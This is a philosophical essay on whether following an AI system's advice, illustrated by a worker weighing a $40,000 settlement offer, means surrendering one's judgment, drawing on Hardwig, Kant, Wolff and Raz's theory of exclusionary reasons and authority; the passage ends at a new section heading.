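# Deferring to AI Advice and the Worry about Surrendering One's Judgment

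## What it means to depend on advice, and the fear of surrendering judgment

Deferring to AI advice means adopting an AI system's answer because the system gave it, not because one has worked it out oneself. People do this with legal, medical and financial questions, often on points they cannot check. Philosophers argued about such reliance long before AI systems existed. In the theory of knowledge, they asked what a layperson may believe on a scientist's or physician's word, and in political philosophy, they asked what happens to a citizen's own opinion when she obeys the law. Some hold that a person who defers gives up her judgment, which is irrational or a failure to govern herself. Others hold that the word of a good enough adviser may properly replace one's own reasons. Still others treat an adviser's word as one more reason, perhaps a very heavy one, to weigh with the rest.

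Suppose a woman has sued her former employer over unpaid wages, and the employer offers $40,000 to end the case. The offer expires on Friday, and she has no lawyer. She describes the dispute to an AI system, uploads the letters and asks whether to accept. The system recommends accepting and explains what courts tend to award on such facts, what a trial would cost and how likely she is to lose. She can read the whole answer, but she can't tell whether the estimate of her chances is any good, whether the court decisions it cites resemble her case, or whether it leaves out something important.

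### Epistemic dependence

If the claimant comes to believe that $40,000 is more than she would get at trial, she has no evidence of her own for that belief. This is epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on someone else's word without having, or being able to assess, the evidence for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) started from a list of his own beliefs of this kind. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

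Hardwig explains how a belief that rests on an expert's word can be rational. An expert, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition p. A layperson, B, lacks those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has them, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. B then has good reasons to believe p. On Hardwig's view, B's reasons are evidence about A and not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence for it, and a chain of people who each trust the next must end with somebody who has that evidence. Hardwig knew that other philosophers would want to call B's reasons indirect evidence for p, and he thought the label mattered little as long as they granted that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

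Someone who relies on an expert may not have done the inquiry, may lack the talent ever to do it, and may be unable to judge the expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig thought this person's belief could still be rational, and his main argument is a reductio. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on someone's beliefs than that person could know alone. If rational belief required evidence of one's own, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

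He then claimed that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Hardwig argued that a patient should not read up a little on his problem and then diagnose himself, and the same reasoning would apply to the claimant if she planned to spend the week reading employment law and then make up her own mind. A layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are good, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Asking a second expert about the first does not make her independent either, because she then depends on both.

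Hardwig thought experts share this weakness with amateurs. Physicists take most of physics on trust. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it had been reached. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might call for.

Hardwig allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and detect the bias. When the best experts disagree, in his view, the layperson should suspend belief or, if she can't, admit that she is choosing on some nonrational basis. His argument also requires the layperson to have good reasons to think the expert has done the work. If the expert is a physicist, credentials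 and the opinions of other physicists provide some of those reasons. Hardwig's argument doesn't help a layperson decide whether she has comparable reasons to rely on an AI system.

### Advice, command and persuasion

Nobody has ordered the claimant to settle. Much of the literature on surrendering judgment concerns commands, so it matters whether the worry also applies without one. David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, gives a reason to think it does. He starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that authority transfers a decision from one person to another, and he points out that this also happens where there is no authority to command. A man who follows his doctor's advice, or does what a friend asks, lets the doctor or the friend make the decision, though he isn't obeying either of them.

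According to Owens, a command is distinctive because the person who issues it intends to put someone under an obligation just by issuing it. A doctor giving advice has no such power. Her patient may be obliged to follow the advice, for example because he promised his insurer that he would, but the obligation comes from the promise. Owens also distinguishes taking advice from believing it. If a doctor convinces her patient that he should go to the hospital, but he stays home out of fear, he believes the advice but doesn't take it.

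The same distinction applies to responsibility. When an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the soldier can send the angry owner to the officer, provided the order is valid and falls short of an atrocity. Owens thinks that only obeying a command or a threat shifts responsibility in this way. If he is right, the claimant who lets the system settle the question still has to answer to her family if the decision turns out badly. The system's recommendation may explain what she did, but it does not make anyone else responsible for the decision's faults.

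Deferring also differs from being persuaded. Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) notes that someone who hears a command may come to see for himself that the act is right. He then acts on the force of an argument that the speaker only brought to his attention. Benjamin McMyler's *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) draws a similar contrast for belief. When a climate scientist tells a layman that human activity is warming the planet, she expects him to take her word for it rather than assess an argument, even if his own experience of the weather suggests otherwise.

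AI systems blur this contrast because they nearly always attach an explanation to their advice. The claimant may well feel persuaded by the explanation even if she is really deferring to the system. She can test this by asking what she would have done if the system had recommended going to trial and explained that just as fluently. If she would have found that explanation equally convincing, then she was deferring all along, because she could not check whether the explanation she received supported the advice.

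Finally, authority over belief differs from authority over action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority, which provides reasons to believe something. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to do something. The system gave the claimant both a forecast about the trial and a recommendation to sign. She could accept the forecast and still decline to sign, perhaps because she wants a judge to hear what happened. Disagreement also seems to affect the two kinds of authority differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a soldier can think an order mistaken and still respect the officer's authority, but a person who thinks a forecast mistaken has already stopped treating the forecaster as an authority on the point. McMyler thinks philosophers make too much of this difference.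 The soldier thinks, roughly, that he wouldn't do the thing without the order, and a listener can likewise accept a friend's improbable story that he would never have believed without the friend's word. I think this similarity is enough for an argument about obedience to bear on belief, though other differences between the two remain.

### The case that deference surrenders judgment

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant complained about people who let a book understand for them, a pastor have a conscience for them and a physician decide their diet. He called their condition tutelage, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. He blamed people for it only when they lacked courage and resolution, not when they lacked the capacity to reason. He thought most people have that capacity but are too lazy or timid to use it.

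The handbook chapter *Kant on Enlightenment* distinguishes two images Kant used for the condition. The first is a toddler in a wheeled walker, who isn't really walking. Similarly, a person who accepts an expert's conclusion without grasping the grounds for it isn't, in Kant's strict sense, thinking about the matter. The claimant is in this position regarding her odds at trial. The second image is a child on leading strings, who does walk, while an adult behind him steers. An employment lawyer would be in that position if she worked through the file herself and then let the system steer her to its conclusion.

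Kant's complaint is narrower than its tone suggests. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls it too drastic when applied to paid experts, since dividing up intellectual labour obviously makes sense, but finds more merit in the examples of the pastor and the book. Kant did not object to testimony on empirical matters. He thought a report of a great man's death could amount to knowledge if the local authorities announced the burial. He wanted people to think for themselves about what reason can settle unaided, above all morals and religion. Hardwig, who quotes Kant's maxim "think for oneself" and dismisses the ideal behind it as romantic, therefore attacks a broader thesis than Kant's. Kant could let the claimant rely on a well-informed source about the likely award at trial, but not about whether it would be wrong to take the money and keep quiet about the employer. He gave a reason close to Owens's,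 that the clergyman who tells a man what to do will not, and cannot, carry the responsibility for his doing it.

In Wolff's more general version, people have a standing duty to take responsibility for what they do because they can choose how they act and reason about their choices. Taking responsibility means trying to find out what one ought to do, which involves gathering knowledge, predicting outcomes and examining one's motives and principles, and then making the final decision oneself. An autonomous person may listen to advice, but he makes it his own by determining whether it is good. Wolff says he learns as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following proofs he did not think of, rather than as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of places they cannot see.

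The claimant is in the position of someone listening to an explorer. By Wolff's standard she has forfeited her autonomy, though only on this question, and she remains responsible for the outcome. The standard is severe. Wolff thought American citizens had an obligation to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy. He also conceded that the obstacles to complete autonomy in the modern world might be insurmountable, and that forfeiting it to one's doctor can be reasonable. But he still counted a reasonable forfeiture as a loss of autonomy, and that is the part of his view that later writers have had to answer.

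If "determining whether it is good advice" means checking the adviser's reasoning, the claimant can't do it, but perhaps she can if checking the adviser's record is enough. Wolff's mathematician example supports the stricter reading, but his example of a sinking ship supports the looser one. A passenger may decide to do what the captain says because everyone else is following the captain and confusion would lead to deaths. Wolff counts this passenger as autonomous because the passenger takes the captain's orders into account simply as a fact about the situation. It is hard to see why an adviser's good record could not be a fact of the same sort.

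The political theorist Richard Friedman made surrender part of his account of authority. In that account, someone who accepts an authority treats it as sufficient that a person entitled to rule has prescribed the act, and does not wait for reasons that he understands and finds satisfactory. Richard Flathman, another political theorist, pointed out that many writers who agree on little else accept some description of this kind. They include the anarchists William Godwin and Wolff, moderate defenders of authority such as John Rawls and Raz, and enthusiasts such as Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt. Since authority's defenders accept it too, the surrender is not a caricature invented by its opponents. Friedman's description also fits the claimant, who could not insist on reasons she can assess even if she wanted to. The fit is imperfect because Friedman's ruler has a right to rule, while an AI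 system has at most a better chance of being right.

That difference limits one way of justifying the surrender. Murphy holds that political institutions become authoritative because people surrender their judgment to them, which he regards as a form of consent. This reverses the usual view, on which people ought to surrender their judgment because the institution already has authority. Murphy's account may explain how citizens come to owe obedience, but it does little to justify the claimant's surrender, because consent cannot make a forecast more accurate.

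### The argument in steps

Stripped of its political setting, the surrender argument runs as follows.

1. A rational person acts and believes according to the balance of reasons as she herself sees it.
2. A person who defers lets the adviser's answer settle the matter, whatever she herself makes of the balance.
3. So a person who defers does not act or believe according to the balance of reasons as she sees it.
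4. So deference is irrational or, if governing oneself consists in acting on one's own assessment, a loss of autonomy.

The first step seems obvious, since it is hard to say what else a person could act on, but McMyler shows how much follows from it. If a reason required a person to suspend her own judgment, following it would cut her action off from her responsiveness to reasons, so she would be acting for something that is not a reason. On this version of the argument, deference is incoherent, so nobody has to show that autonomy is a moral duty, which Wolff had assumed without much argument.

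The second step is clearest when the two opinions conflict. Suppose the claimant has read her own pay records and thinks $40,000 is far too low, but the system still recommends accepting. If she signs, she seems to act against her own view. If she had no view to begin with, the recommendation does not override one, and a defender of the argument has to rely on Wolff's complaint that she never deliberated. That complaint is weaker if she could not have deliberated usefully by Friday.

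Those who think an adviser's word may replace one's own reasons reject step 1. Raz holds that some reasons, which he calls exclusionary, are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, so a rational person will sometimes decline to act on her own view of how her reasons balance. Others reject step 2 because they think an adviser's word should only be weighed along with everything else. On their view, if the recommendation is weighty enough to decide the matter, the claimant who signs has followed her own judgment about all her reasons, including the fact that a reliable source disagrees with her.

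McMyler thinks that most epistemologists hold this second view of testimony without saying so. Some treat a speaker's word as ordinary evidence, others compare it to what a person sees, and hardly any think it requires a listener to suspend her judgment. He calls them theoretical anarchists because they deny authority over belief just as Wolff denies authority over action. They accept Wolff's step 1 and disagree with him only in thinking that a person can rely on experts as much as she likes without violating it.

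Hardwig is harder to place, but he is nearer to the people who reject step 1. Although his layperson has good reasons to trust the expert, which sounds like weighing, he denies that those reasons are evidence for the expert's conclusion, and he expects her to give up an objection that still seems good to her.

Rejecting step 1 may answer the charge of irrationality more fully than the charge of lost autonomy. Raz accepts the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy but argues that authority is compatible with it. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, replies that even if Raz's account of authority is correct, the tension between authority and autonomy remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. For example, the claimant might get more of what she wants from her life by following good advice while deciding less of it herself.

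### Letting Claude decide

In late 2024, a humorous post on X played on this worry by describing the "Claude Boys", high school students who carried Anthropic's AI model Claude everywhere, constantly asked it what to do, and would "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". According to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, hundreds of people online then adopted the identity, or at least performed it. This is weak evidence about how students make decisions, but it suggests that people found the picture easy to recognise.

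The essay takes seriously an imagined proponent of deference, who argues that people neglect large numbers of distant victims, are confused about morality, fail to coordinate and often fail to satisfy even their own preferences. People would have reason to follow a system that did better on all four counts. Philosophers such as Kant and Rawls also asked people to look beyond their own point of view, but people had to form the impartial judgment themselves, whereas an AI system gives it to them already formed.

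Cosmos Institute's main reply is that choosing, struggling and learning from error are part of a good life, so even perfect results would leave a person undeveloped if she had no hand in reaching them. This reply does not depend on the first step of the surrender argument or on AI systems making mistakes. It is a stronger objection to asking Claude about everything than to asking it about a settlement. Few people shape their own lives by estimating what a court will award. The claimant is more likely to do so by deciding how much a public hearing matters to her, but Claude's recommendation involves that decision as well as the estimate.

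The essay also raises the difficulty of knowing whether deference has gone well. People's satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI system served them if the system also shaped what they want. This weakens any case that proponents make from people who report being happier with the choices a system helped them make. If the claimant says a year later that she is glad she took the $40,000, part of her gladness may come from the explanation that persuaded her to take it.

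## How a reason can tell you to set other reasons aside

Raz's reply to the surrender argument begins with a person who decides sensibly without acting on the merits of her choice. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. It may be very good, but it may also contain something that would make it a bad bargain, and she is still considering another proposal from a few days earlier. After a long and upsetting day, she tells a friend that she is too tired to trust her judgment. The friend replies that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann admits that she is rejecting it, but not because she thinks the reasons against it are stronger. She can't tell tonight whether they are, and her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on the merits at all.

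The investment's likely return and its risks are first-order reasons, which count directly for or against an action. Ann's tiredness is a second-order reason, a reason to act or not to act on certain other reasons. It bears on whether she should act on her view of the return and the risks, not on whether the investment is good. Because it is a reason against acting on those first-order reasons, it is one of Raz's exclusionary reasons.

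The claimant with the $40,000 offer lacks the legal knowledge to estimate her chances at trial. Her ignorance gives her a reason not to act on her own estimate, much as tiredness does for Ann. But while Ann can let her midnight deadline pass, if the claimant did nothing except distrust herself, the offer would lapse on Friday and she would have turned the money down by default. An exclusionary reason only removes considerations, so she also needs something to act on.

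Raz often pairs an exclusionary reason with a first-order reason for a particular act, and he calls the pair a protected reason. Heuer, in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet someone for lunch. The promise gives her a reason to turn up and a reason not to stay away because she is a bit tired or because a neighbour is having a nice brunch. If an AI system's recommendation worked like this, it would give the claimant a reason to accept the money and a reason not to refuse it because of her own estimate.

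### Excluding, outweighing and cancelling

Ordinarily, when two reasons conflict, a person weighs them and acts on the stronger, so strengthening the weaker one enough reverses the decision. Strengthening an excluded reason does not have this effect. In *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, Adams gives the example of Kelly, a vegetarian, and a tasty hamburger. Making the burger tastier brings Kelly no closer to having a reason to eat it, because vegetarians do not decide whether to eat meat based on its taste.

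Raz's example is Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy weighty reasons to disobey. Jeremy concedes that the friend may be right but says it makes no difference, because it isn't for him to decide what is best. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, explains why Raz thinks it would be a mistake to describe Jeremy as weighing the order against his friend's reasons. Suppose Jeremy disobeys and is right about the merits. Raz expects the officer to have conflicting feelings, because Jeremy did what the merits favoured but was wrong to act on them. If the order had merely been a weighty reason that was outweighed by others, the officer would have nothing to hold against him.

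Excluded reasons also stay in force, so excluding them differs from cancelling them. Heuer describes a parent who promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests. If the best school is expensive and far away, the parent keeps the promise by choosing it, but the fees and the commute remain burdens and reasons against it, and the parent may reasonably regret them. Heuer also describes a kind of luck that would make no sense if exclusion wiped reasons out. If the system wrongly advises the claimant to accept, but she misreads the answer as advice to refuse and goes on to win $90,000, she is lucky because the reasons she meant to set aside favoured a trial all along.

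Raz rules out only acting on the excluded reasons. Heuer quotes him as saying that a person may think of them but "must not base his action on them". Perry infers that authority requires no surrender of judgment in the strong sense, because someone under authority may still form an opinion about what she ought to do. The claimant can go through her pay records every evening until Friday and conclude that $40,000 is too low. She can keep believing this as long as she doesn't act on it.

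Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, thinks this permission is too broad. He agrees that a person may think through the excluded reasons as an idle exercise, but argues that a legitimate directive also rules out seriously reopening the question they bear on. This seems right about the claimant, because if she goes through her records to decide whether to overrule the system, she has not yet deferred to it.

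### Authority as a service

Ann sets her own assessment aside without putting anyone else's in its place. Raz's theory of authority explains when someone else's assessment should replace our own. He calls it the service conception, because an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the underlying problem as whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and concedes that many readers found his solution implausible and perhaps too thin.

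The solution starts from the dependence thesis, according to which an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The system meets this standard if it recommends accepting the offer because of the likely award, the cost of a trial and the claimant's need for money. It would fail if it recommended accepting because it generally favours settling, whatever the facts of her case. A directive can satisfy the thesis and still be mistaken, because the thesis concerns only the reasons on which the directive is based.

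Raz's normal justification thesis, which *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes in full, describes how one person would normally show that he has authority over another. He would show that she is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she accepts his directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Perry mentions two ways to meet this test. An authority may be wiser about the matter, or it may be able to do something that individuals can't do separately, such as getting everyone to drive on the same side of the road. A system that advises one claimant about one settlement doesn't coordinate anyone, so it could meet the test only by judging the matter better than the claimant would.

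The preemption thesis is the further claim that a directive should replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on, rather than add to them. Suppose the claimant faced a hundred offers like this one, and would judge sixty correctly by herself while the system would judge eighty correctly. She gets eighty right if she always follows the system. If she follows it only when she agrees, she is acting on her own view every time, so she gets sixty.

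Raz also requires that deciding well matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. And people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani examines in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

### The arbitrator

Raz's clearest case of one reason replacing others is arbitration. Two people who can't settle a dispute ask a third person to decide it and agree to do as she says. Her decision is supposed to reflect the considerations on each side. Raz calls both the considerations and the decision dependent reasons. The decision gives the parties a reason to act even if she has weighed the considerations badly. Otherwise, they would have to settle the dispute themselves to find out whether to obey.

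A party who weighs the decision alongside the considerations it reflects mistakenly counts those considerations twice. This is Raz's objection, as Moore (2023) recalls in *Requiem for a Concept*. Suppose the claimant kept no written record of her overtime, and the system has already lowered its estimate of her chances for that reason. If she treats the recommendation as one reason to settle and her missing records as another, she counts the missing records twice. The same error can push her towards refusing. If the system has already allowed for her manager's helpful emails and still recommends settling, the emails are not a new reason to refuse.

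By the same reasoning, a recommendation can exclude only the considerations it was based on, because those are the only ones it can replace. If the claimant forgot to upload a message in which her manager admits the underpayment, she should give it to the system and ask again rather than ignore it. She shouldn't weigh the message herself, because she is no better at judging its legal effect than she was at judging everything else.

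The comparison with arbitration fails at one point, because the parties agreed in advance to accept the result and the claimant did not. Moore stresses that the parties' agreement is what gave the arbitrator the power to bind them. The claimant has no such obligation to comply, so she would wrong nobody by ignoring the recommendation, but she still has the same reason as the parties to avoid counting considerations twice.

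### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. The distinction is his answer to the kind of worry that arises here, that if a recommendation replaces the claimant's own assessment, she has to accept it however wrong it is. Imagine adding up about thirty numbers, exactly one of which is a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong, although it may be off by less than one. Another total may be off by several thousand and still look ordinary, and nobody will find the error without redoing the addition.

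If people could disregard an authority whenever it made a great mistake, they would lose the benefit of having one, because they would have to redo its reasoning every time to learn whether a mistake was great. They can disregard it for clear mistakes without losing that benefit, because they can see those without redoing the reasoning. Raz declined to say whether legitimate authority is limited in this way. He claimed only that an authority with this limit could still do its job.

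The claimant could therefore refuse to follow an answer that names the wrong employer, misstates the offer as $14,000, or gives a total for six months of unpaid wages that is less than one month's wages. She needs no legal knowledge to see these errors. But an obvious error only gives her a reason not to rely on that answer. It doesn't show that her own estimate was right, and it may be as harmless as the missing fraction in the sum. She would do better to correct the error and ask again, or look for a lawyer, than to go back to the estimate she had good reason to distrust on Monday.

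The errors she can't see are more dangerous. An answer with no visible mistakes may still put her chance of losing at 70 percent when it is really 30. Checking for clear errors won't protect her from that, and neither will judging the answer by how well it is written.

On Raz's account, the claimant still has several things to judge when she defers. She has to decide whether this system judges wage disputes better than she does. She also has to decide what to hand over, which may be the forecast about the trial but not the question of how much a public hearing matters to her. And she has to watch for clear errors. Other people will judge these things differently, and Perry notes that Raz expects the reach of authority to vary from person to person. An employment lawyer reading the same letter may have no reason to defer about the odds.

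This is how Raz can reject the first step of the surrender argument, that a rational person acts on the balance of reasons as she herself sees it. The claimant who defers acts on her own judgment about whose view of that balance to follow. She may be able to make that judgment, since it concerns advisers rather than wage law.

### Whether weighing could do the same work

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, accepts that exclusionary reasons are a coherent idea but denies that anyone ever needs one. He points out that considering an offer is itself an act, and that a person can have ordinary reasons for and against doing it late at night after a bad day. Ann can weigh those reasons, decide not to consider the offer, and let it lapse. Jeremy can likewise treat his order as a very weighty first-order reason that is outweighed only in exceptional cases, such as gross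 injustice. Himma adds that Raz invented these characters and stipulated that they use exclusionary reasoning, so they can show that such reasoning is possible but not that rationality ever requires it. Hatzistavrou, who is far more sympathetic to Raz, also finds it unclear whether a strong headache is an exclusionary reason or just a first-order reason not to decide about money.

Himma's redescription works well for Ann as long as she never opens the papers. But suppose she has already read them and formed the impression that the investment is excellent. A reason not to consider the offer no longer helps, because she has already considered it. She needs a reason not to act on her conclusion, as does the claimant who has studied her pay records. Himma could reply that Ann should give her impression very little weight. That may be correct, but a reason to give a consideration less weight than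 it seems to deserve is a reason about that consideration, so it still looks like a second-order reason.

Perry develops this last idea by treating exclusion as a strategy for people who are unsure what the balance of reasons requires. He thinks Raz mistook one such strategy for the only one. A person may also have a reason to treat a consideration as weightier, or less weighty, than it seems to her. Excluding a consideration is the extreme case, in which she gives it no weight. Perry calls Raz's distinction between first-order and second-order reasons a major contribution and tries to extend it, although Himma lists him among the writers who reduce exclusionary reasons to heavy first-order reasons. Perry is mainly interested in judges, who in his view can't apply earlier decisions properly without some grasp of the values behind them.

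On Perry's proposal, the claimant might cut the weight of her own estimate by nine tenths rather than ignore it entirely. Whether she should depends on how reliable her estimate is. In the example of the hundred offers, if she feels very sure about many of the twenty that the system gets wrong, and about few of the others, she would get more than eighty right by overruling the system only when she feels very sure. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, each exception she makes will tend to reduce the number she gets right.

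Gur, according to Himma's summary, denies that it is ever reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. Some of the cases that make this objection attractive are not problems for Raz. His account doesn't exclude evidence the system never saw, and it can allow the claimant to disregard the answer if the system has made a plain error. The case is harder when she has a letter that seems to her to prove her claim, the system has read it and discounted it, and she can't tell whether she or the system is right. Under complete exclusion, she would have to give her impression of the letter no weight, and it is hard to see why that should hold for every person and every letter. Adams defends exclusion but allows that it can come in degrees. That seems right, and it brings his view close to Perry's on this point.

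Weighing can still lead someone to count the same considerations twice. A careful, well-informed person could avoid this without excluding any of them, by giving the recommendation only the force that the considerations she already knows about don't account for. The claimant can't do this because she doesn't know how much her missing records, or the emails, contributed to the answer. Exclusion gives her a simple way to avoid the error. The three examples Himma discusses do not include the arbitrator case, where this problem arises.

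Himma also finds it counterintuitive that a reason of self-interest could require a person to act against the balance of her own interests. This objection bears directly on the claimant's case, which is mostly about her own interests. I agree that such a reason would be counterintuitive, but she doesn't need one. She sets aside her own estimate of where her interests lie because she expects to serve them better by following the system's estimate.

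Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, helps to distinguish these two things. He defends the view that people ought to do whatever the balance of their reasons favours. In his main example, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's schooling solely on the basis of the son's interests, but Colin's other reasons tip the balance towards a different school. On a common reading, Raz thinks Colin ought to act against the overall balance. Kiesewetter answers that in some cases a person can do what the balance favours without acting for the excluded reason, so the balance still determines what he ought to do. Where a person can't do this, he argues, no undefeated reason excludes the considerations that tip the balance. Even if Kiesewetter is right, Raz's reply to the surrender argument still holds, because the first step of that argument concerned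 the balance as the person sees it. The claimant can agree that she ought to do what her reasons really favour and deny that her own reading of them is the best guide.

### Whether anyone can choose her reasons

Raz defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act *for* certain reasons, which makes it a reason about motives. The claimant can decide whether to sign, but it is less obvious that she can decide to sign because the system recommended it and not because she is sick of the dispute. Adams quotes the philosopher Daniel Whiting, who objects that "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason". Moore made a similar objection decades earlier, based on the principle that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it.

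Heuer's account of Raz gives a partial answer. Raz asks people only to avoid acting on the excluded reasons, not to act from a chosen motive. Heuer adds that the exclusion applies only when those reasons go against what the protected reason requires. Someone who has promised to come to lunch can come out of duty or because she loves the restaurant. She violates the exclusionary reason only if she stays away on an excluded ground. By the same logic, the claimant can sign from any motive and must only avoid refusing the offer because of her own estimate of the odds.

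That answer still leaves a problem when someone refuses for mixed reasons. Suppose the claimant turns the money down mostly because she wants a judge to hear what happened, a consideration she never handed over to the system, and partly because $40,000 looks low to her. Moore reports that he never found Raz discussing such cases. It seems enough to ask whether she would have refused without the excluded thought that the offer is low, although people are often bad at answering such questions about themselves.

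Adams thinks the objection about motives is decisive against Raz, so he redefines exclusionary reasons without appealing to motives. On his account, an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from counting towards a certain kind of choice. His model is the rule in American criminal trials that keeps out a confession if the police obtained it illegally. The rule removes the confession from the jury's decision without showing that it is unreliable or providing evidence of innocence. Adams contrasts this with undercutting, in which a further fact about a thing removes the support it gave. If someone adds a rotten ingredient to Kelly's burger, it is no longer tasty, so taste no longer favours eating it. Kelly's vegetarianism leaves the burger as tasty as before.

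This version avoids Whiting's objection because it doesn't require anyone to choose a motive. Some of Raz's defenders dislike it for a different reason. Heuer argues that a reason can't stop being good just because another reason excludes it. Moore, who disagrees with her on most of this topic, also thinks that valid reasons always keep their weight. Adams can reply that the disqualified reason keeps its force for other kinds of choices.

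Adams's account fits advice less well than it fits trials and vegetarians. A purpose such as protecting defendants' rights gives a court grounds to ignore a true and relevant confession. The claimant has no comparable purpose. She wants to get the decision right, and she would have every reason to use her own estimate if it were any good. The problem is her reliability, as it is for Ann, whose tiredness doesn't change the kind of choice she is making. Adams says he isn't trying to defend Raz's particular uses of exclusionary reasons. His defense of them may well succeed, but probably not for the kind that someone taking advice would need.

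### The financial expert

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, attacked the service conception with a case very close to AI advice. He imagines that he has good reasons to provide for his retirement and that a financial expert knows far more about how to do it than he does. He would do better by following her directives than by deciding for himself, and he has no sufficient reason to prefer making his own choices. She therefore seems to meet the normal justification thesis. Yet Darwall argues that although she can tell him what he should do, she has no right to order him to do it, and he has no duty to obey her.

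McBride points out that Darwall can make this objection without relying on his own theory of authority, because Raz held that exercising authority involves appealing to a duty to obey. If the thesis can be true of someone nobody has a duty to obey, it doesn't identify practical authorities.

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority and denied that his thesis implied otherwise. He replied that she has epistemic authority, which means that Darwall should believe her about pension funds because she is the expert. Once Darwall believes that a certain fund is the best one for him, he knows what to do as well as she does, so he would gain nothing by treating her word as a directive, and the normal justification thesis is no longer met. McBride draws two principles from this reply. The first is that an adviser fails the thesis on a question once her instruction has made the other person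 as knowledgeable about it as she is. The second is that the instruction can have this effect only if the other person is able to know that she knows better.

The reply has the odd consequence that the expert is the better judge only until she speaks, because speaking removes the advantage that would have given her authority. McBride, who takes no side, observes that on these principles Raz's thesis wouldn't even classify her as an epistemic authority without some addition. Directives that coordinate people don't have this problem. Drivers have a reason to keep to one side of the road because the legislator picked it, and they couldn't have worked out which side to choose even if they had known everything the legislator knew beforehand.

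Nobody thinks the claimant owes obedience to an AI system, so Darwall's point about rights does little to weaken her case. Himma's distinction between two uses of the normal justification thesis, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, shows why. Someone might use the thesis to justify a person's decision to accept a certain adviser as preemptive, or to explain what makes a state's rule legitimate. Deferring to AI advice involves only the first use. The expert has no right to command Darwall, but that does not show he would be foolish to follow her.

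In McBride's discussion, Raz reads the expert's directive as conditional: if Darwall is going to invest in a pension fund, he should invest in this one. The expert would need to know a great deal about the rest of his life to tell him unconditionally to invest. A system that advises the claimant to accept is in the same position. It may be well placed to say that accepting is the better choice if money is what she cares about, but much less so to say whether money is what she should care about.

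### Whether advice can exclude

Raz originally held that a knowledgeable friend's advice about the stock market is an exclusionary reason. Moore thinks Raz was mistaken about what advice does. When a forecaster predicts rain, the reasons for and against a picnic stay the same, because fresh air is still good and getting wet is still bad. The forecast changes only what people should believe about whether they will get wet. In the same way, advice to settle doesn't change how much money the claimant would win at trial or how much she needs it. Moore credits Heuer with noticing that Raz apparently changed his view of advice in his 2010 reply to Darwall.

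Moore argues that if it is rational to believe that an expert's advice reflects one's reasons better than one's own later thinking would, it is also rational not to go over the question again. He calls this a heuristic exclusionary reason, a reason not to deliberate further about certain considerations. Raz objected that nobody has a reason to stop a person from going through the arguments for amusement, as long as she doesn't trust her judgment enough to act on it. Moore answered that the reason is against reopening the decision, and going through the arguments for amusement doesn't reopen it. Hatzistavrou's distinction between idle review and serious reconsideration supports this answer. Star also tries to explain exclusionary reasons in terms of evidence, as part of a broader view that reasons for action are a kind of evidence about what one ought to do.

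Advice by itself, then, does not seem to exclude any reasons. The claimant has a reason not to act on her own estimate because she is a poor judge of lawsuits, and she had that reason before the system answered, just as Ann had hers without consulting anybody. The recommendation gives her something better to act on if the system is the better judge. If it were a worse judge than she is, the same recommendation would give her no reason to set anything aside. A lawyer's advice works in the same way, since the explanation does not depend on the adviser being human or having a right to command.

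This conclusion is weaker than the one Raz first drew about advice, but it is enough to block the first step of the surrender argument. It also makes belief the main issue, because the claimant signs based on what the system has led her to believe about her chances. It is a further question whether an adviser's word can replace a person's reasons for belief as well as her reasons for action. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose view McMyler discusses, holds that it can.

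## The case for letting an AI's answer replace your own reasons

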